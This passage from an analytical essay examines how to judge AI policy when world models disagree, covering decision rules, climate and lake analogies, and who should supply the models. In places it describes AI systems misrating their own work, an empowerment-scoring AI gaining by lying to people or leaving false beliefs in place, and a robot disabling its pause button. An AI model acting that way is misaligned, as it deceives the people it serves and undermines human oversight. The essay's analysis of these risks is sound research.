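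Koçak and colleagues used models from three developers. DeepSeek and Claude did each task independently, and GPT-4.1 compared their results with the source and made the final decision. This setup should catch mistakes peculiar to one model. It would help less if all three tended to read an unstated value judgment as a causal claim. That shared error would make the debate look more like a dispute over the world model than it is.

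When AI systems estimate retained choice, the most worrying error they can share is a missing variable. If ten systems all leave out the possibility of irreversible dependence, they will all favor quick deployment, and their agreement will make that recommendation look safer than it is. Disagreement would be more helpful because it could lead someone to the assumption they differ on.

People's opinions aren't independent either. FRI's participants thought one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds, meaning other superforecasters for the skeptics and respected alignment researchers for the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly expected such a change to reflect new evidence. But if everyone relies on the same few people, hundreds of matching opinions may contain only a few independent judgments.

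### When a system rates its own effects

A developer may ask an AI system to help judge what AI is doing to people's role in the world. Anthropic, for example, used its own models to rate how far they had automated its research. This is practical because people can't read every record of an AI system's work. But whatever causes a system to make a mistake may also cause it to overlook that mistake when it reviews the result.

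Suppose a system completes 100 research tasks and makes a serious error in 30 of them. An independent reviewer who misses a tenth of the errors will rate 73 tasks as successful. If the system reviews its own work and misses half the errors, it will rate 85 as successful. If a later version makes as many errors but presents them so convincingly that it misses two-thirds of them, it will rate 90 as successful. A chart of these self-ratings would show improvement, even though both versions completed 70 tasks without a serious error.

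A system could also grade its own work too harshly. Either way, the developer can measure the error by having people check a random sample without knowing which system did the work, and by keeping the same reviewer when the system changes. Using a model from another company helps to the extent that the two models miss different mistakes.

Retained choice is harder to assess because there may be no finished task to check. To judge whether people are becoming dependent on a system, an analyst needs to know what they could do without it. If the system supplies that estimate, it supplies the part of the world model that determines how it is judged. A wrong estimate can have serious consequences. For example, Heitzig and Potham's robot disables its pause button if it underestimates people's unaided power. A better source for the estimate would be a trial in which people do without the system for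 a while, if they can do so safely.

In FRI's survey from April and May 2026, 58.3% of experts expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Only 36.9% of the public agreed, and 39% expected people to get worse. Someone who decides well with an AI adviser but poorly without one could be evidence for either view, so even a fair trial would have to specify which abilities matter.

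### Forecasts that change what happens

The forecasters in these surveys can influence the events they predict. Three concerned participants lowered their risk estimates because policymakers were paying attention, which earlier warnings had helped bring about. In 2026, FRI's panelists disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a much larger one occurred.

A simple invented formula shows what this does to accuracy. If nobody publishes a forecast, the risk of a disaster is 30%. Each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough precaution to lower the risk by half a point:

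risk = 30% − ½ × forecast.

If an expert publishes the original figure of 30%, the risk falls to 15% and the forecast becomes wrong. Only a forecast of 20% stays correct, because the risk after publishing it would be 20%. The expert who said 30% did more to protect people, but would look alarmist beside one who said 20%.

Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, describes how this could happen when governments and companies use language models to plan for an uncertain future. Errors are difficult to notice on hard problems, so users trust the models too much and supervise them less. Others then take this use as a recommendation. Pilditch also includes declining human skill and increasingly similar decisions in this feedback loop. He doesn't measure how often the loop occurs, but where it does, a prediction that people will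 need AI advice would come true partly because people acted on the prediction.

When a forecast strongly influences the outcome it predicts, more than one forecast can be accurate. Suppose 80% of governments will hand their budgets to AI systems if a respected forecaster predicts that most will, but only 20% will if the forecaster predicts that few will. Forecasts of 80% and 20% would both be accurate if published, so past accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. If the handover is hard to reverse, the two forecasts also lead to very different futures, so a world model used to measure how much choice people retain has to treat publishing a forecast as an action.

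## Rules for judging when the models disagree

In each of the six cases, a conclusion about what people or machines could still bring about depended on an assumption that a reasonable person could have made differently. The cases differ in which assumption mattered and in whether data could have settled it before anyone had to act.

| Case | What altered the conclusion | Could data have settled it? |
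|---|---|---|
| A machine that learns its own model | Scoring unfamiliar states as promising or as noisy | Yes, by visiting them, if the machine survives |
| World2 and World3 | Adding a stock of technology, or changing three constants by 10% | Partly, but scenarios with very different endings fit the same decades |
| The climate and economy model | Searching the same equations by another method | No, this needed better computation |
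| The metric of human power | Lowering the estimate of people's rationality | Yes, by observing how people choose |
| Three accounts of the AI transition | Changing what drives AI progress and what keeps people in control | Partly, and perhaps only after the important decisions |
| Forecasters' disagreements | Different causal claims about what happens once AI is capable | Mostly not by 2030, since the best question would close about 5% of the gap |

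Errors in a single number were the easiest to correct. For example, researchers could estimate how rational people are by watching a few hundred of them choose from menus. Missing variables and wrong causal links were harder to find, because a model with these errors can still fit the past well. Irreversible dependence on AI is even harder to detect, because the clearest evidence would come too late to be useful. People may therefore have to choose a policy while the models still disagree.

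### Five rules applied to one decision

In the deployment example, quick deployment leaves 32 end states (5 bits) under model A, where people keep control, and one (0 bits) under model B, where dependence is irreversible. Gradual deployment leaves four end states (2 bits) under both models. Let p be the probability that model A is true. Five rules give the following results.

| Rule | Quick deployment | Gradual deployment | Verdict |
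|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average in bits | 5p | 2 | Quick if p is above 0.4 |
| Highest average number of end states | 1 + 31p | 4 | Quick if p is above about 0.097 |
| Best worst case | 0 bits | 2 bits | Gradual |
| Smallest maximum regret | 2 bits | 3 bits | Quick |
| Dominance | Better under A | Better under B | None |

If p is 0.3, the two averages rank the options differently. Quick deployment averages 1.5 bits, which is less than 2, but 10.3 end states, which is more than 4. Bits count doublings, so going from one end state to two adds as much as going from 16 to 32. Averaging bits therefore gives more weight to avoiding a world with only one end state left. Whether that weight is right is a value judgment that no discovery about AI will settle.

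Both averages need a value for p, and under deep uncertainty people can't agree on one. A common response is to treat all the models as equally likely. Quick deployment then ranks higher, with 2.5 bits to 2. But suppose the modelers split model B into two versions, one in which people depend on a single company and one in which they depend on many, with the same end states in both. Equal weights then give model A only a one-third chance. Quick deployment averages 1.67 bits and ranks lower, although nobody has learned anything about the world.

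An analyst can reply that the choice doesn't require an exact probability. Someone who puts p at 0.5 and someone who puts it at 0.9 disagree a lot about the world, but both should choose quick deployment under either average. A disagreement about p affects the choice only when the estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so people who know the threshold can focus on whether p is above or below it.

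The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, and it gives the same answer in bits and in end states. But that answer depends only on the most pessimistic model, so the rule would still favor gradual deployment even if quick deployment left a million end states under model A. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, says the rule often leads to decisions that are too conservative.

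The result also depends heavily on which models the analyst includes. Suppose that in a model C, rivals who deploy quickly will take control from anyone who holds back. Quick deployment leaves 2 bits under this model and gradual deployment leaves 0. If the analyst includes all three models, each option has a worst case of 0 bits, so the rule no longer ranks gradual deployment first. If the analyst includes only A and C, quick deployment is better under both models and ranks first under all five rules.

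A defender of the worst-case rule could break the tie by comparing the second-worst scores, then the third-worst. Quick deployment scores 0, 2 and 5 bits across the three models, and gradual deployment scores 0, 2 and 2, so quick deployment wins. But this tie-break makes the outcome depend on model A, the most optimistic of the three, which is odd for a rule that people adopt out of caution. A better defense is that guarding against the worst case makes sense when a loss would be permanent and the list of models is credible.

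Under the dominance rule, we choose an option only if it does at least as well as the alternative under every model and better under at least one. Often neither option qualifies, as here with models A and B, but the rule is still useful for discarding bad plans. If a badly run version of gradual deployment left two end states under both models, people who disagreed completely about A and B could agree to drop it.

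### Regret in a climate decision

Regret is the amount by which an option falls short of the best option under a given model. Quick deployment has no regret under model A and 2 bits of regret under model B. Gradual deployment has 3 bits under A and none under B. The minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is quick deployment. Adding model C doesn't change this, because quick deployment is also the better option under C.

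Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, applied this rule to climate policy. They built 100 model structures by combining five estimates of how warming damages the economy, five scenarios for population, growth and emissions, two climate models, and different assumptions about removing carbon from the air. They found the best policy for each structure, then calculated how well each policy would do under every structure.

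The policy with the smallest maximum regret reaches zero emissions in 2050. About 80% of the candidate policies take longer, and 30% don't reach zero until after 2100. Rennels and colleagues also calculated the policy with the highest average welfare when all 100 structures count equally. It reaches zero nearly thirty years later than the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

Minimizing regret favors fast cuts because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. The largest regret is about fifteen times as high. The worst cases come from models in which warming has a lasting effect on economic growth.

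Aversion to regret may not explain the whole thirty-year difference, because the candidate with the lowest *average* regret also reaches zero in 2050. If regret is lost welfare and all models count equally, minimizing average regret is the same as maximizing average welfare, since the best attainable welfare under each model is fixed. (In the AI example with p at 0.5, quick deployment is half a bit ahead on both criteria.) Something else must then explain why the lowest-average-regret policy differs from the highest-average-welfare policy. Rennels and colleagues may have picked the lowest-regret policies from their 100 candidates without restricting the average-welfare policy to that list, or they may have measured regret and welfare in different units.

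Minimax regret isn't always the cautious choice. It favors rapid emissions cuts in the climate study and quick deployment in the AI example, because in each case moving too slowly would be a worse mistake than moving too fast.

The oddest feature of minimax regret is that adding a policy can change which of the others it selects. Suppose a third policy trains people to do without AI, leaving 16 end states (4 bits) under model B but only two (1 bit) under model A. Quick deployment now has a regret of 4 bits under model B, because it leaves people with 0 bits when they could have had 4. The training policy also has a maximum regret of 4 bits, under model A. Gradual deployment's maximum is still 3 bits, so the rule now selects it instead of quick deployment, even though the outcomes of both are unchanged.

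The switch is defensible because adding the training policy shows that people have more to lose under model B than the first analysis assumed. Comparing every option with the best possible policy for each model, as Rennels and colleagues did, also prevents a poor addition to the list from changing the result. This is feasible for a path of emissions, but nobody has a complete list of AI policies from which to find the best.

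Regret, like averages, depends on whether empowerment is measured in bits or in end states. Suppose gradual deployment left eight end states instead of four. In bits, its maximum regret would be 2 and quick deployment's would be 3, so gradual deployment would rank first. In end states, its maximum regret would be 24 and quick deployment's would be 7, so quick deployment would rank first.

### Guaranteed viability: a lake and its farms

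All five rules compare fixed options, but people managing something for decades can adjust their actions as they go, and may only need to stay within certain limits. Alvarez and colleagues study how managers can do this when they disagree about the model.

Their example is a lake that receives phosphorus from nearby farms. Too much phosphorus feeds algae and harms wildlife, residents and tourism. The concentration P in the lake changes at the rate

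dP/dt = L − bP + r × P^q / (m^q + P^q).

L is the amount of phosphorus flowing in, and b is the rate at which the lake loses it through outflow and settling. The last term is phosphorus that the sediment releases back into the water. It has a maximum of r and reaches half of that when P equals m, and q determines how steeply it rises. Farmers and local authorities can change L, but only at a limited speed. They want to keep L high enough for farming and P low enough for a clear lake.

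A mayor and a farmers' representative agree on these limits but believe in different values of b and r, so their viability kernels differ. Alvarez and colleagues show that the rule of staying where the two kernels overlap can fail, even though both people think those states are safe.

Suppose the lake is in the overlap, but at the edge of the mayor's kernel. According to the mayor's model, the only safe action is to cut the inflow as fast as possible, and the farmers' representative also considers that action safe. But if the mayor's model is correct, the lake will then move outside the representative's kernel, into states the representative considers hopeless.

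The guaranteed viability kernel avoids this problem. It is the largest set of states within the limits from which a single rule for choosing actions keeps the system inside the set, whichever of the admitted models is true. The rule can respond to the current state of the lake but can't depend on knowing which model is true. Requiring a single rule would also have exposed the problem with the two groups of experts who agreed that people could stay in control but disagreed about which policy would achieve it.

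Alvarez and colleagues then calculated such a kernel for Lake Bourget, the largest lake entirely within France, using an imagined committee of four. One member trusts the published values, another is unsure about q, and a third is unsure about b. The fourth uses a different formula, in which the sediment releases more phosphorus when concentrations are low. There is a set of states that all four can accept when the limit is about 25 micrograms per liter, and there is still one when the limit is 15.

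The committee then keeps the stricter limit but also treats m as uncertain, between 26 and 27 micrograms per liter. This range is less than 4% wide, but it empties the kernel, so no guarantees remain.

The same thing happens in the AI example if people require an option to keep at least four end states under every model they admit. Gradual deployment meets this standard if they admit only models A and B, but neither option meets it once they also admit model C.

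An empty kernel means that no course of action is safe against everything on the list, not that disaster is certain. The list may be longer than anyone intended. If one person believes that b is 2.1 and r is 100, and another believes that b is 2.2 and r is 80, the general method guards against every combination in between. It also guards against a lake that switches from one combination to another over time, which neither person expects. A group that gets an empty result can loosen its limits, allow stronger actions, or take measurements that narrow the ranges.

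Computing time restricts the method to small models. With only two state variables, the 25-microgram case took about 16 minutes on a laptop-class processor, and the case where m was uncertain took about two hours.

### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

Robust decision making, a method from RAND, doesn't require a guarantee. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the analysis backward, because analysts begin with a plan instead of a forecast. The method has four steps:

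1. The people involved list their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions.
3. They search the results for conditions that separate the plan's failures from its successes.
4. They compare alternatives, or improve the plan and start again.

In 2007, RAND used the method to help a water agency in Southern California revisit its 25-year plan, which had ignored climate change. The analysts ran the plan in 200 cases and counted it as a failure if total costs, including the cost of shortages, were at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases.

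Three of the six uncertain factors explained the failures, but only when they occurred together. Rainfall had to fall by at least 10%, the share of rain reaching groundwater had to fall by at least 3%, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected. The agency could therefore focus on this combination.

The analysts then tested a version that kept the same early actions but had the agency check the gap between supply and demand every five years and respond if it grew too large. The number of failures fell to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan that also recycled more water and stored more in wet years. That plan failed in 25 cases. A more ambitious plan would have removed almost all the failures, but it was harder to carry out.

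Counting the cases in which each plan fails is useful for comparing plans across the same cases, but a different set of cases could change the comparison. A plan that fails in 120 of 200 cases doesn't necessarily have a 60% chance of failing, because the analysts chose the range of assumptions and nobody knows how likely each case is.

The method can also find an assumption that would reverse a verdict if it were changed. In 2007, Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that after a large attack, Congress would pay nothing to people without insurance. RAND varied 17 factors and found that this assumption and the likelihood of an attack causing over $40 billion in losses mattered most. If Congress compensated the uninsured at almost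 any level above zero, the guarantee would save taxpayers money.

In the AI example, researchers using this method would look for conditions under which quick deployment leaves fewer than four end states. This happens only if people become dependent on the systems, dependence destroys more than 28 of the 32 futures, and this can't be undone. If any condition is absent, quick deployment does at least as well as gradual deployment under models A and B. Researchers could study each condition separately, even if they can't agree on the probability that all three hold.

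As with the million runs of World3, the search can't reveal a variable that nobody included. Lempert and colleagues don't claim it can, and their approach lets a skeptic add a condition and run the plan again. In California, the analysis helped build support for the water plan even among people who doubted climate change, but the people involved shared the goal of a reliable and affordable water supply. Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, address the harder case where people disagree about what the problem is, and demonstrate robust decision making on a model of a lake. Disputes about AI are often like this, since one person may want to prevent a takeover while another wants to prevent a monopoly.

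### When waiting helps

The California agency gained most from being able to change course. A similar approach to AI would be to deploy gradually, keep options open, and decide once researchers have resolved the disagreement between the models. This works only if waiting produces evidence relevant to the choice and the postponed option remains available. Both conditions depend on how the world responds to action, so the models can disagree about them too.

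Suppose models A and B are equally likely, and a free test will reveal which is true before anyone has to choose. People who wait for the test can deploy quickly under A and gradually under B, for an average of 3.5 bits. Deploying quickly without waiting averages 2.5 bits, so waiting adds 1 bit.

Waiting for the test helps less when the test is less reliable. If the test is right 80% of the time, waiting yields an average of 3 bits. If it is right 60% of the time or less, waiting is no better than choosing quick deployment immediately. Even a result favoring model B would leave at least a 40% chance that model A is correct, so quick deployment would still be at least as good as gradual deployment.

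Delay can also cancel the benefit of a perfect test. If late deployment lets people settle only three of the five large questions under model A, they get 3 bits there instead of 5. Waiting then averages 2.5 bits, no better than deploying immediately. People lose much more by waiting under model C, because rivals take control in the meantime.

Economists have reached different conclusions about the speed of AI adoption because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about AI's dangers as time passes, however much they use it. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, then as long as none occurs, μ changes at the rate

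dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ),

where λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if one were coming. If λ is 0.1 a year, ten quiet years reduce μ from 20% to about 8%. Some parts of the economy may be unable to give up AI after a disaster, so it is best to adopt it slowly at first and speed up as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth in the technology's abilities is generally a reason to adopt it more slowly. The possible damage grows with those abilities, while a short delay costs little compared with the long-run benefits.

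Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms come to light only through use. His model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period and causes damage d if AI is harmful, and the second period counts for δ times as much as the first. If people can reverse adoption, they should adopt AI fully at once when the probability of harm is below

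(1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

(The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in this denominator, but its own proof implies a plus.) If they can't reverse it, the limit for full adoption is

b / ((1 + δ)d − δb).

With invented values of 1 for b, 4 for d and 0.9 for δ, the limits are as follows.

| Assumption | Adopt fully at once if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|
| Use reveals nothing | 25% |
| Use reveals harm, and people can reverse adoption | 39% |
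| Use reveals harm, but people can't reverse adoption | 15% |

With a 20% chance of harm, people should adopt AI fully if they can reverse the decision and only partly if they can't, even though the benefits and damages are the same in both cases.

Each assumption about learning probably suits some harms. Testers can find out before release whether a model helps people write malware, but dependence is likely to appear only after years of use. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that regulators decide whether a system needs a limited trial before release, then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. Such a trial would let regulators learn about a system before full adoption, but a short one would reveal little about slow changes in people's skills and institutions.

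Waiting for better AI systems may not settle the dispute either. Pilditch argued in 2024 that two difficulties limit any reasoner, human or machine: the number of possible combinations of decisions, evidence and explanations grows explosively, and some uncertainties can't be resolved when the decision is due. He thought AI could well become better than people at such problems. More capable systems may reduce the first difficulty, but they can't examine data from a transition that hasn't happened.

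Gradual deployment alone wouldn't show whether model A or model B is true, but a deliberate experiment might. A city could use AI heavily for several years and then go without it for a month. If essential services failed and nobody could restore them, that would be evidence for model B. If the city coped, that would be weaker evidence for model A, because a city, unlike a whole civilization, can hire people from places that have kept their skills.

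## Who should supply the world model

If a city went without AI for a month, its residents might fail to restore a service even though the AI system they had switched off had the information they needed to do it. Whether they had the power to restore it depends on whether the analyst uses the residents' beliefs, the evaluator's model, or the way the world actually works. The choice matters even more when the evaluator is an AI system that acts on the empowerment score.

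### A tunnel that nobody remembers

Suppose the people of a mountain valley want to be able to reach a hospital before dark. They know one route, a high pass, and everyone agrees that it gives them a 30% chance of arriving in time. An AI system has found old maps that show a railway tunnel, and its model gives a 90% chance that the tunnel is still open. An open tunnel always gets people there in time, but anyone who finds it blocked has no time left to try the pass.

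| How the analyst scores people's power | Before the system tells them | After it tells them |
|---|---|---|
| Their own beliefs | 30% | 90%, if they trust the system |
| The system's model, assuming they take the best route | 90% | 90% |
| The system's model, predicting what they would do | 30% | 90% |
| The true dynamics, if the tunnel is open | 30% | 100% |
| The true dynamics, if the tunnel is blocked | 30% | 0% |

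(The last two rows also predict what people would do.)

If the score is based on people's own beliefs, the tunnel doesn't count as an option until they hear about it. The system therefore has a reason to tell them, but it has a stronger reason to lie. Convincing them that the pass always works would raise their score to 100%, which is higher than it would be if they learned the truth about the tunnel.

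If the analyst uses the system's model and assumes that people always take the best route, the tunnel counts as one of their options even if they don't know about it. Telling them about it therefore doesn't raise their score. The system could keep raising their score by discovering new routes without ever telling them.

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 metric avoids this by using two estimates. It uses a person's own estimate of the chances to predict what they would do, then scores their power by the AI system's estimate of how well that would work. The people in the valley would take the pass, so their score is 30% until they learn about the tunnel, which gives the system a reason to tell them. Heitzig and Potham expect that such a system would share useful information and teach skills, but they call this an intuition and haven't derived it.

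The metric doesn't always reward honesty. If people wrongly believe that a dangerous shortcut is closed, correcting them might tempt some to use it, so the system would score higher by leaving the false belief in place. The metric also counts what people can attain with the system's help. For example, a tunnel with a gate that only the system can open would count as their option as long as the model predicts that the system will open it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges a related problem with research. A system might share all its findings and still gain more power than people do, because only the system can understand some of them.

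The true dynamics are what the other readings try to estimate. If the tunnel is open, people have a route whether or not anyone knows about it, though they won't use it until they hear of it. If it is blocked, they don't have that route, and telling them about it makes them worse off. No evaluator can score by the true dynamics directly, but an evaluator who cares about them has a reason to check. If the system sends someone to look first, people can take the tunnel if it is open and the pass if it isn't, so their chance is

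0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 30% = 93%,

instead of 90%. A system that scores by its own model would also see this gain, but only because its model allows for a blocked tunnel. If it were certain that the tunnel was open, checking would look pointless.

The most useful score of a civilization's retained choice predicts what people would do with what they know, both with the AI system's help and without it. Suppose a company claims that people could still run the power grid by hand because its AI system's world model includes the procedure. Unless the operators also know the procedure, the company is counting an option they couldn't use without the system's help. A score based on what people know still relies on the evaluator's world model, so it matters who the evaluator is.

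### Five candidates

| Candidate | Knowledge | Interest in the verdict | Claim to authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Know most about their systems' abilities and failures | Earn more if the verdict favors deployment | Answer for their products, but nobody elected them |
| AI systems | Can combine more evidence than any person can read | May have learned to produce convenient models | Have only what people delegate to them |
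| Expert panels | Know the methods and can draw on several fields | Have reputations, funders and past predictions to defend | Strong on facts, weak on what counts as a loss |
| Governments | Can demand confidential data, but may lack technical staff | Want tax revenue and military advantage | Can claim a mandate if elected, but only from their own citizens |
| Affected public | Know which choices they value and what they can do unaided | Gain the benefits and suffer the losses | Strongest on what counts as a loss, but future people have no say |

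Developers can't simply leave the world model to their AI systems, because a system may overlook its own mistakes and several systems may share the same ones. Governments may count only some people's choices. In the RAND report *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want people in general to "retain meaningful agency" as they live alongside AI. According to a summary of the same title by Yuan (2026), the report finds that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding futures that take away their capacity for self-determination. But protecting a state's self-determination doesn't guarantee that its citizens will keep their own.

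Another RAND report, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), is even narrower. It recommends that the United States avoid strategic disaster and maximize its decisionmakers' long-term options. This is a reasonable aim for a national security strategy, but a world model built for it would have variables for what officials can do and might have none for everyone else.

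None of the five candidates is strong in every column. The public could decide what counts as a loss, and experts could estimate how likely it is. This division works only if people can build a model without making value judgments.

### Values inside the model

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists often can't keep value judgments out of their work. Her argument rests on inductive risk, the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough. That decision depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

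Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals develop cancer without exposure, so researchers must decide how large a difference between exposed and unexposed animals counts as an effect. A stricter standard makes them less likely to blame a harmless chemical but more likely to clear a dangerous one. Only a better test, such as one with more animals, can reduce both errors at once.

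A test of dependence on AI would involve the same trade-off. Suppose researchers switch off AI in a town and watch ten essential services. Each service has a 10% chance of failing if the town can cope without AI, and a 40% chance if the town is dependent on it. If the services fail independently, the choice of threshold has the following effect.

| Researchers call a town dependent if | Towns that can cope but get the label | Dependent towns that escape it |
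|---|---|---|
| At least 2 services fail | 26% | 5% |
| At least 4 services fail | 1% | 38% |

The data can't show which threshold is better. Someone who fears permanent dependence would choose two, and someone who fears delaying a useful technology might choose four.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to this kind of argument in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let decision-makers choose what to do based on their own values. In the town, researchers would report how many services failed and how likely that result is in each kind of town. The deployment example already works this way, because one person can estimate the probability of model A while another decides whether to average bits or end states.

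Douglas answers that researchers take risks before they report anything, when they choose a method, decide which data are sound and interpret unclear cases. In the town, someone has to choose the ten services and decide whether a hospital that stays open but cancels operations has failed. Decision-makers who see only the final probability can't apply their own values to those choices.

Parker's *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* sets out a similar argument about climate models by the philosopher Eric Winsberg. Climate scientists estimate probabilities from the spread of results across their models. That spread depends on earlier decisions about which physical processes to include and how to simplify them. Evidence often doesn't settle those decisions, so social values influence them. For example, modelers may work hardest on surface temperature and drought because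 people care about them. Nobody can now correct for this influence, because many people made the decisions over decades and the effects of those decisions interact.

Parker thinks Winsberg exaggerates. Modelers may add a process because they already have the code for it or understand it best, which is a practical reason and not a social value. She also points out that scientists can report coarser estimates, which depend less on any single decision. For example, in 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judged that warming in each emissions scenario was "likely" (at least 66% probable) to fall between 40% below and 60% above the models' average. Slightly different models would probably not have changed that judgment.

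Coarse estimates don't remove values completely. Parker describes, without endorsing, the further reply to Jeffrey that even a wide range can be wrong, so anyone who publishes one has judged the remaining risk of error tolerable. Whether the IPCC manages to keep values out is still in dispute. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* rejects the philosopher Gregor Betz's argument that it does. Stamenkovic (2024) takes a middle position in *Straightening the 'value-laden turn'*, arguing that scientists should minimize the influence of outside values when they accept or reject claims, even if they can't eliminate it.

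Another reason to try is democratic. In *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, Bright (2017) finds in W.E.B. Du Bois's work a defense of value-free science based on the role of science in a democracy. If experts build their own tolerance for error into a model of the AI transition without saying so, voters can't easily substitute theirs.

Modeling can therefore be separated from valuing in part, and how far depends on the kind of model. A short written model, such as A or B, has so few assumptions that its author can list them all and let others change them. Winsberg's objection applies more strongly to a world model that a neural network has learned. Its developers chose the training data and what to reward, and no one can easily trace how those choices affect its estimate of what people can still do.

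The division of labor is still worth attempting. The public, directly or through elected representatives, could decide which choices matter and which errors are worse. Developers could supply data about their systems, and independent experts could build the models. These experts would still make some value judgments without noticing, which is one reason to have several groups build models.

### One model, one vote

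Climate scientists already compare models from many groups. Running a single model with more settings can't show what the model leaves out, and the million runs of World3 had the same problem. *The end of model democracy* (Knutti, 2010) gives the example of a climate model with no carbon cycle.

When Knutti wrote, the main international comparison included about 25 models, and the IPCC mostly relied on simple averages across them, an approach he calls "one-model-one-vote". A weakness of this approach is that several institutions had submitted two or three models that shared code. Research suggested that the collection behaved like only five to ten independent models.

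The collection wasn't a systematic sample of the possibilities either. *Multi-model ensembles in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020) discusses the criticism that it is an "ensemble of opportunity", made up of whatever models happen to exist. Knutti notes that each group usually submits its best model, adjusted to fit the same observations, and that no group tries to produce extreme results. He also suspects some social pressure, since being in the middle of the crowd is more comfortable when nobody can measure the right answer. The models may therefore agree more closely than the evidence justifies.

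Giving better models more weight requires someone to define "better". A model that simulates the Indian monsoon well may be poor at predicting Arctic sea ice. Knutti writes that in most cases, a model's fit to obvious measures of the present climate has little or no relation to what it projects. Models can also fit the past for the wrong reasons. They have reproduced the observed warming with different combinations of climate sensitivity to greenhouse gases and cooling from particles in the air. Knutti thinks it would be easier to agree on discarding a few very poor models, such as those that violate the conservation of mass, than to agree on the best one.

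Climate scientists have since developed schemes that reduce a model's weight if it fits observations badly or closely resembles other models. The combined prediction depends on how they choose to set these weights. Suppose three near-copies predict 2°C of warming and a fourth, independent model predicts 4°C. With equal weights, the average is 2.5°C. If the three copies share the weight of one model, it is 3°C. If the independent model's weight is then halved because it fits past observations less well, the average is about 2.7°C.

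People who model the AI transition could borrow the basic procedure. Several groups would evaluate the same policies over the same horizon with the same measure of retained choice, each using its own model. This would be much better than comparing *AI 2027* with *AI as Normal Technology*, which use different variables and address different questions.

But the analogy with climate science has limits. Climate models share well-tested physics and produce the same kinds of output, such as temperature and rainfall, so averaging them usually makes some sense. Averaging an account in which people keep control with one in which they permanently lose it would describe a future that nobody predicts. Climate scientists can also test their models against past climates, but there is no past AI transition to test against. Finally, companies, voters and governments react to forecasts, unlike the atmosphere.

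AI developers also have different interests from most climate research centers, because they sell the products whose effects they would be assessing. They control much of the evidence that other modelers would need, too. A comparison of whatever models exist could therefore include many from developers and few from anyone who would lose from the developers' decisions.

### Who checks the risk models now

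Developers still write most of the risk assessments for their own systems, but new laws in the United States require them to disclose more. In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the third state, after California and New York, to impose transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require them to hire an independent auditor every year.

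The act places most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Developers must publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and the act protects employees who raise concerns (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its audit duty begins a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so as of October 2026 no developer has had to undergo an audit under the act.

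The law firm also argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since developers of the most advanced models will operate in all of them. If so, the Illinois auditors could matter well beyond Illinois. But they check whether a developer has complied, not whether its world model is right. Suppose a developer's safety framework covers cyberattacks and biological weapons but has no variable for people's growing dependence on its systems. The developer could follow the framework perfectly and pass its audit without adding that variable.

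Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The accompanying voluntary code of practice lists loss of control among these risks. Assessing loss of control is closer to measuring retained choice than reporting incidents is. However, people might still be able to shut down any individual model but lose the ability to manage without AI models altogether.

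Unlike a yearly auditor, outside evaluators who work inside a company could question an assumption while the company is still deciding whether to train or release a system, and could see evidence that the company doesn't publish. But they would depend on the company for access. Their disagreement would help the public only if they had the right to publish it and the company couldn't easily replace them.

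### Publishing the verdict under a critic's model

None of these arrangements would automatically show the public how much a claim about retained choice depends on its world model. One proposal would have anyone who makes such a claim publish the model behind it and the verdict under a critic's model. A short table could present this information for quick and gradual deployment.

| Item | What the statement would contain |
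|---|---|
| Measure and horizon | Number of attainable end states, in bits, after fifty years |
| Whose knowledge | Assumes that people know how to reach each end state |
| Verdict under the claimant's model | Quick deployment ahead by 3 bits |
| Verdict under the critic's model | Gradual deployment ahead by 2 bits |
| Disputed assumption | Whether people can recover from dependence |
| Where the ranking changes | If dependence destroys more than 28 of the 32 futures |

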